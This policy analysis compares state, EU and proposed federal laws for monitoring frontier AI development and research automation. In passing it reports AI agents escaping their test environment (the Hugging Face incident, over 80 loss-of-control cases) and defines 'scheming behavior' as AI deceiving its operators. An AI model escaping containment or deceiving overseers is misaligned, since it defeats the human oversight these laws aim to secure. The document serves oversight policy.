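Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Later amendments made it much more like SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October that all three states had enacted such laws.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published before Illinois's governor had signed SB 315, sets out the bill's main differences from California's law. Under SB 315, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers also have to keep the state informed of who owns them and other details of their business. A government cannot monitor companies it doesn't know exist, and a standing register would help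 it notice new ones.

New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential company data. The state can also make detailed rules under the law, so it may be able to improve the reports without new legislation.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. An auditor could notice that a company's risk summaries leave out an important internal model, whereas an emergency agency could not tell this from the summaries alone. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that Illinois does not license the auditors. Several federal bills would override some or all of these laws if Congress passed them.

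### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies at a much lower threshold and gives officials stronger powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, concludes that the EU system covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP would know before starting that it would pass the threshold, and would do so about a twelfth of the way through, or about three days into a 35-day run. The Commission can therefore hear about a model weeks or months before it is finished. It can also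 designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

Developers must keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the EU AI Office on request. The documentation includes the model's number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use. An official with these figures for every model could track growth in compute and efficiency directly, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate it from outside.

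OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Two requirements in the safety chapter are especially relevant to a government watching for superintelligence. Signatories have to tell the Office when they expect to develop a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also have to consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

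A developer's forecast could warn officials of a major advance well before a test could detect it. The forecast may be biased, because a company that predicts an imminent danger invites closer supervision. Still, officials could compare forecasts from several companies and later check which were accurate.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can proceed in stages:

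1. It requests documents or information, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model over the internet or by other technical means, including its source code.
3. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers and refusing access to a model are both grounds for a fine.

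For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, so refusing would be far more expensive than in California. The Commission does not have to announce that it has requested information or begun an evaluation, so a lack of announcements is poor evidence about how actively it is using these powers.

The Act's main weakness is its focus on models that companies put on the European market. It excludes research and development before that point, and under its preamble purely internal use generally does not count either. A company could argue that a model it used only for research in California was outside the Act, however capable the model was. The EU might then be unable to use its power to examine that model. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but lets the company report it in summary.

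The deadlines for reporting serious incidents also differ:

| Rules | Deadline after discovery | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | up to $3 million for later violations |
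| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack two or three days after discovering it in July. If California had treated the attack as a critical safety incident, the company could have waited until early August to report it. Even a 72-hour deadline would have expired at about the time of the public announcement. Shortening the deadline would therefore have helped officials less than widening the definition of such incidents, which determines whether officials hear about them at all.

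### Legal limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

American officials can demand only the information that a statute allows. Critics of Executive Order 14110 argued that the defence production law it relied on did not cover reports on AI safety. Such arguments became stronger in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. Clear legislation from Congress would avoid the problem. State legislatures can act without a federal statute, but they still have to obey the Constitution.

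The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts are most tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, and more suspicious of rules that make it state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws because they required companies to state opinions. One law made social media companies report to the state on how they handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The second case is especially relevant because the court applied the First Amendment even though the assessments were confidential.

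A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise requires it to give opinions about catastrophic risk. The state would reply that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a question of safety, not controversial speech. The state's argument seems stronger, but the outcome is uncertain. A duty to report training compute, test scores or the number of chips used for research would be easier to defend, because these are facts about the company's operations.

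Under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, an agency can demand a company's records if it has legal authority, the request is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. The company must usually be able to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. Officials would generally need a warrant to enter a developer's offices and inspect its computers. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI is not among them. Random inspections of a company's computing logs would therefore need careful legislation or the company's consent.

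Trade secrets are a form of property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value by publishing them. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that publication could amount to taking a company's property if the government had promised confidentiality when it collected the data. A company had a much weaker claim if it knew from the start that officials might disclose the data. xAI relied partly on trade secrecy when it sued over a separate California law on training data, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That law makes companies publish information, whereas reports to an agency raise less difficulty if the agency keeps them secret.

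### How governments protect the reports

Each system keeps some company information confidential. The Defense Production Act restricts the publication of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. The EU AI Act requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect business secrets and source code.

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see the summaries. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could then ask for the full version.

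SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government and the state legislature, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. If a summary contained signs of rapid acceleration, staff at the emergency agency might be unsure whether they could tell CAISI, which is far better equipped to understand those signs. The state should settle this before such a summary arrives.

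Keeping reports confidential makes it easier for companies to be candid and for governments to defend the reporting rules in court. It also prevents the public from judging the quality of the reports, as happened with Executive Order 14110. Publishing regular industry-wide totals would help, but with only five or six companies covered, each might be able to work out some of its competitors' figures.

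### Reports on danger and reports on progress

Current laws mostly require companies to report dangers, so officials can only infer the pace of progress from those reports. If a company's risk assessments show its models moving from one danger level to the next in 12 months, then six, then three, progress is probably accelerating. But the levels need not be evenly spaced, companies define them differently, and a company can revise its own. A model could also become far better at AI research without crossing any level for weapons or hacking.

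Some companies' frameworks include thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's, for example, is a doubling of the earlier rate of progress. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it can make commitments tied to these thresholds legally binding. But a company can change its commitments if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and its competitors don't have to make any such commitment.

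Incident reports are even less suitable for measuring progress. More incidents could mean more capable models, more testing, weaker security or more honest reporting. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which is alarming, but the number alone doesn't show how much its models had improved.

The abandoned American rule was narrower than SB 53 in some ways, but it would have given the government regular figures on training runs and computing clusters, starting before each run began. The EU can get similar figures by requesting a model's documentation. Neither set of figures would show how much of the research AI was doing. California's quarterly summaries would help show this if they included a page listing the compute spent on experiments, the share of it that AI agents used, and the test scores of the company's best internal model. Companies already have most of these numbers,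 and a court would be less likely to treat them as compelled opinion than the risk assessments companies now have to summarise.

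## Bills written to track self-improving and superhuman AI

No American law yet requires a company to tell the government how much of its research is done by AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August 2026, would let federal testers request this information from companies that had agreed to work with them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over nearly anything the government requested about their largest models. Congress has not passed either bill.

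### Pacing the Frontier

The newer bill responds to Pacing the Frontier, a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

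The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown but not a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic had gone further in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

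On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but SpaceX was notably absent.

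A rough count in Mowshowitz's post, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share of staff who had signed by the first evening at about 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The statement is weak evidence of what most employees think. But many of the people in charge of research at several companies were worried enough to sign, and they have seen internal results that outsiders have not.

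The statement did not commit the companies to disclose anything, though one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, thought the statement played down the danger and doubted that stronger oversight would solve the problem. A government could indeed watch AI research accelerate and still be unable to control the result, but it would have more trouble negotiating or verifying a slowdown if it could not measure the acceleration.

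### The text of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* on 27 August. It went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026). The bill-tracking site PRIA lists Harrigan as the bill's only cosponsor.

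The text of the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) takes up less than four printed pages. It would amend the section of federal law on NIST's work on AI in three ways:

1. The director of NIST could assess trends in AI capabilities that might contribute to scientific breakthroughs, including the ability to do AI research autonomously.
2. Before signing a memorandum to test a frontier model ahead of its deployment, the director would have to make sure it obliged the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to develop that model.
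3. The testing would have to cover the model's own ability to do AI research.

In its press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office describes the first change as directing CAISI to monitor these trends. But the bill does not mention CAISI, and it adds the task to an existing list in the U.S. Code of things that the director "may" do. The director could apparently leave the work undone without breaking the law.

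The bill also provides no money. The existing section authorises spending only up to the 2025 financial year, for which it allowed $93.7 million, and the bill would not extend that authorisation. Congress can still fund the work, but it could be expensive. METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to assess Anthropic alone, so following five companies that closely all year would take about a dozen specialists.

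The director also would not have to publish the assessment or send it to Congress by a fixed date. But a neighbouring section of the code requires the director to keep one committee in each chamber "fully and currently informed" about everything NIST does, so those committees would have good grounds to ask for the assessment.

### What companies would have to disclose

The bill gives three examples of information that the director could request under a testing agreement. One is any metric of AI's role in developing the model that the company already keeps "in the ordinary course of business", such as the share of code that AI writes. Providing it would require little extra work, and officials would see the same figures that the company's managers use. But a company that didn't track such figures would have none to provide, and different companies' figures might not be comparable.

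Officials could also ask for an estimate of how much work AI had been doing without human review, and for the method behind the estimate, since the method can greatly change the result. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at two companies, and people at each company read half of what it writes. One company reports that 45% of its code is unreviewed AI work. The other counts code as reviewed whenever an employee has clicked to approve it, and reports 5%. An official who didn't know the methods would conclude that the first company was far more careless.

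These are only examples, so the director could negotiate for others, including the compute shares that ARI prefers because auditors can check them. But the bill sets no minimum and no schedule, so a director who wanted to please the industry could ask for very little.

All the information concerns how the company developed the model being tested, so it would describe work from earlier months and omit research already under way on the next model. A company that had gone from light to heavy use of AI in the past few weeks could answer every question truthfully and still appear cautious.

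The compulsory test of AI research ability would partly make up for this. If a model did very well on the test while its developer reported little use of AI in research, officials could expect that use to rise soon. CAISI and its British counterpart tested o1 on AI development in 2024, but no law requires such a test. The idea also has some Republican support in the Senate. In June, Senator Jim Banks urged the administration to take self-improving AI into account in any voluntary testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

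The bill has no compute threshold and lets the director decide which systems count as frontier models. This avoids a common weakness, because the bill could cover efficient models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

### What "if any" means

The director would assess trends using "the information, if any," that developers disclosed under their testing agreements, along with information from other sources. The phrase "if any" allows for developers disclosing nothing. A company without a testing agreement would have no new duties and would face no fine for staying silent.

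The bill restricts only the director of NIST, who could not sign an agreement that lacked the required terms. Because the restriction applies to entering into agreements, CAISI's five existing agreements could apparently continue unchanged until they needed renewal.

This condition could backfire if a developer refused to discuss its research, because CAISI would have to turn down an agreement that might have let it test whether the developer's models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer might still show its models to the National Security Agency under Executive Order 14409, since the bill's conditions apply only to NIST. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the director sign anyway, as long as the director told the committees what the company had refused to share.

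In his press release, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), Harrigan argues that the voluntary design lets the government follow these developments without imposing new mandates on American companies or obstructing innovation. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that his office also said participation would stay voluntary. Whitesides argues that action is needed because Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast AI is taking over the training of AI.

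There are other practical reasons for this choice. A company that has agreed to disclose something has little basis for claiming that the government unconstitutionally compelled its speech. Companies already value CAISI's tests, and most would probably accept a few more questions to keep the tests. A short bill without penalties should also pass more easily in a Congress whose Republican leaders oppose heavy regulation.

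The main argument against it is that access is voluntary, and a company whose research had suddenly accelerated would have the most reason to stay silent. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same employee statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

The sponsors' own example also shows the bill's limits. Whitesides pointed out in his release that no federal agency had advance visibility into the Hugging Face attack. Yet OpenAI already had a testing agreement, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release, according to its statement in Nolan. Under the bill, officials could have asked how much AI had helped to build GPT-5.6. OpenAI would not have had to tell them about the escape, or about the prototype unless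 it had helped to build GPT-5.6.

The bill would still be an improvement. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind also covers signs of accelerating progress, but only in general terms. The American bill is more specific and would make the subject a routine part of testing, so officials would not have to request it as a favour.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory programme for evaluating advanced AI.

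The bill applies to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies such a model for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part, and the definition extends to a company that is taking steps to begin the training run. On request, developers would have to provide whatever the programme needed, which could include:

- the model's underlying code and training data
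- its weights
- the software through which people use it
- details of its training and design

With the weights, government testers could run the model on their own computers, without the company watching or choosing the tests, and test it again when they had better tests. The weights would also be a very attractive target for thieves, and the bill does not specify how the department should protect them.

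A developer that failed to comply could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million, with no maximum, for each day of the violation. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, this is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a year of minimum fines would equal 3.65% of revenue. That is far more than California's $1 million per violation, but a company might still pay the minimum for a few weeks to keep a valuable secret.

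The department would test models for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, use by hostile states or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. Incidents also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labour markets. Each developer would receive a formal report on its model.

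### Superintelligence in the bill

The programme would also have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could become superintelligent, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

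1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

A system only has to "match" humans to meet the second characteristic, so the definition includes some systems that most researchers would call human-level. This would give officials earlier warning than a definition limited to AI far better than every expert. The third characteristic is harder to test because competent evaluators might disagree about what a system could "potentially" do and whether it could "plausibly" get around control.

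Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would analyse trends in what models can do, including how far they can automate AI development, and assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence. It would recommend standards and licensing rules, and propose ways to continuously monitor chips and cloud computing. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

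Annual updates are too infrequent for AI's current pace of progress. If the department took the full 90 days to start the programme, it would have at most nine months to test models and write the first plan. At METR's latest rate, the best models' time horizon would grow nearly sixfold in those nine months, so the first test results would be badly out of date by the time Congress received them. The department could brief Congress sooner, but the bill does not require it to.

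### Supporters and critics

Hawley said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". ARI backed the bill in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that Congress needs to take federal oversight seriously if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence.

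An analysis published by MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), welcomed the bill's attention to superintelligence and the plan for permanent oversight. Its main criticism is that companies would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally for years without triggering the ban. The department could still ask for the model's weights, but only if it knew or suspected that the model existed.

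Opponents see the bill as a licensing scheme. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes a system of "testing and approval" and quotes Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". In July 2026 Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed Pacing the Frontier and wrote that it would be negligent not to plan how to slow AI down if necessary. Someone can consistently want the government to have a plan for emergencies and object to a check on every release.

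The bill gives the department less power than Reason suggests. A developer has to take part and provide the materials, but the Secretary could not block a model just because it did badly on the tests. In practice the difference might be small, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on the number of requests the department can make. A Secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material and claim that the developer had not yet complied. A deadline of 30 or 60 days would remove most of this danger without depriving the government of any information.

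Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It acknowledges that the bill gives no direct power to regulate, but predicts that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would become active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. Without enough specialists, the department might learn little from model weights, even if it collected them for every frontier model.

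The threshold of 10^26 operations has become the most outdated part of the bill. Biometric Update warned that better training methods might produce risky models below it, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This would protect companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but a dangerous model could remain outside it until Congress acted.

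The bill also has no continuous system for reporting incidents. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who considers testing before deployment important but "not enough" and wants companies to report harmful events after deployment.

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have replaced the 2025 text. In September 2026 they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In their letter, they argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Unless they pass first, both this bill and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors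 will have to reintroduce them.

### The 2024 forerunner

An earlier Senate bill would have combined reporting with a veto. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department with $50 million and the power to hire up to 50 specialists outside the usual civil service rules.

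Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test them and send the results to the office, which would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have blocked a release. Owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to identify their foreign customers.

The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have had a lot of information about computing power and weapons, but it could not have demanded a test of how well a model could do AI research. It would also have had to study unforeseen risks, but the first study was not due for three years. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill omits the explicit veto and covers a much wider range of dangers.

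### An unreleased model that does most of the research

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory starts using a new internal model, A, in January and does not plan to sell it. Within weeks, A is doing most of the laboratory's research. Its main task is to build a second model, B, which the laboratory intends to release in September. CAISI tests B in August. Both models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the laboratory has a testing agreement that meets the terms of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The table shows what each bill would add if it were already law.

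| | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials could learn | How far AI helped to build B, how much of that work nobody reviewed, and how well B can do AI research | The code, weights and training details of A and B, and how both perform in government tests |
| When | August | As early as January if they ask about internal models, but perhaps not until B's release, or ever for A |
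| From whom | The laboratory's own estimates and CAISI's tests | The laboratory's files and the Energy Department's tests |
| If the laboratory has no testing agreement | Nothing | The same as before |
| If the laboratory decides not to release B | Probably nothing | The same powers, but less reason for officials to ask |
| If A and B each took 6×10^25 operations | The same as before, if NIST counts B as a frontier model | Probably nothing |

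Under the House bill, the government would learn of the change around seven months after it happened. By then, the best models' time horizon would have grown nearly fourfold at METR's latest rate. A stronger model might already have replaced A, and officials would have no right to ask about that model unless it had also worked on B. They would have a good estimate of how AI built B, but they might never see A.

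The Senate bill could produce information much sooner, but only if officials thought to request it. The Energy Department could ask every covered developer each month which models it was using internally and for what. A laboratory that wanted to withhold this information might reply that A was not covered because it was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A court might well reject that argument, since the laboratory was using A to build a commercial product, but A could be obsolete before the lawsuit ended.

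Officials who obtained A's weights could find out how capable it was and still not know how much of the research it was doing. The Senate bill does not list that information among the materials a developer must provide, although the department could request it as necessary to the programme. Under the House bill, officials would ask the right questions, but at the wrong time and only of willing companies. The Senate bill gives officials stronger powers but sets no routine that would make them use those powers on A.

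Congress could combine the House and Senate bills and add the early disclosure that MIRI wanted. If developers had to notify the government within two weeks of first using a new frontier model in their own research, officials would learn about A by the end of January or early February. They could then ask the House bill's three questions every quarter and use the Senate bill's powers to test A directly. The notice could be a single page and would not require anyone to approve A or delay B.

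A much more drastic proposal would also cover A. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage, presumably including internal use. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. A legislator who wanted only the information would have to accept these other measures, and a laboratory that feared prison over A's capabilities would have a strong reason to conceal them.

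## Information powers in the broader frontier AI bills

Three broader proposals before Congress in December 2026 would have the government collect information as part of a system for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, and two House Democrats and a Republican have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

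The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organizations, or verifiers, which are private auditors that the government licenses or recognizes. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies instead.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan began with a much larger text, written with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June 2026 they released it as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces this part to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, and explains that CAISI's director would have overseen assessments of American and competitors' AI systems. This would have made following AI progress part of CAISI's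 permanent work.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Congress would still have had to provide the money in its annual budget. The full amount would pay for 200 specialists if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads.

The draft also contained early versions of the FRONTIER Act's reporting and auditing rules. LawAI compares the draft's transparency section with the laws in California and New York, and notes that another section would have let CAISI run a system of private auditors. But the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

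The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill was much shorter than the June draft and stricter in some ways. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, it would give companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and would create the first federal register of frontier developers.

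However, the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI and instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would oversee how companies manage catastrophic risk but would have no general duty to find out how quickly AI is improving. Compared with the June draft, a government preparing for superintelligence would learn more about particular dangers but probably less about AI progress.

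### What the July bill would collect

The July text covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Larger companies have more duties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that an auditor would check only whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, while a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety practices were good enough.

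| | Every frontier developer | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | No minimum | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What triggers a report | A release or a serious incident | Also the end of each quarter and year | Also a verifier's review, at least every six months |
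| What officials learn | Risk assessments of new models, and details of incidents | Also the safety framework, the company's owners and a summary of risks from internal use | Also the verifier's findings and how the company will respond |
| Coverage of internal use | Incidents only | Quarterly summaries | The verifier examines it |
| Who inspects | Nobody | An outside auditor, once a year | A licensed verifier, continuously |
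| Inspectors' access | None | Whatever they need to check compliance | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| Confidentiality | Companies can redact what they publish but must send officials the full version | The same | Verifiers' reports are also exempt from public-records requests |
| Start after the bill becomes law | Release reports at once, incident reports within about six months | Quarterly summaries within about six months, most other duties after a year | Up to a year after officials license a verifier with room for a client |

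Most violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $30 million, or 0.3% of that revenue. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft already had daily penalties of this size, while the state laws cap the total for each incident.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much broader than California's. Losing control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were above the compute threshold. It might also have had to report many of the other incidents in California's lawsuit. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent that left its test environment for a minute.

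For the largest companies, most of the new information would come from verifiers. The process would work like this:

1. The company gives the verifier access to its records, staff and systems. The verifier has to disclose any important limits on that access in its report.
2. The verifier sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
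3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether those plans are adequate. The company sends the results to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment.
4. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

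The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The July text does not require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Its quarterly summaries, like California's, cover only catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary could require this information without a new law, because the bill allows regulations that add to the contents of verifiers' reports. The reports could then have to include, for example, the share of research compute that AI agents use.

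The compute threshold would be harder to fix. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, even though more efficient training keeps reducing the compute needed to train a capable model. The bill would not cover a highly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold, so a verifier would have no duty to assess it.

### The December proposals

Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revision is the least prescriptive of the three December proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his release on Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

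*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations (SAFE) plan in November. The plan would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency powers against dangerous models. The sponsors published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

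| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |
| Who inspects | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over models | Emergency orders, at first for up to 45 days | Can block dangerous models | Must approve advanced models before release | Can block dangerous models and limit the growth of capabilities |
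| Stronger state laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incidents | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Narrower bills would also require some disclosure. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. This might help researchers and copyright owners, but officials would learn little from it about unreleased models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would cover research automation, but only at companies with testing agreements.

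### Private or government inspectors

Writing in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company. The bills differ on whom these monitors should work for.

Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, and some of the people they need already do similar work at METR and other organisations. Private verifiers are also less exposed to political pressure. A government inspector with an embarrassing finding might be told to keep quiet, as CAISI reportedly was in June.

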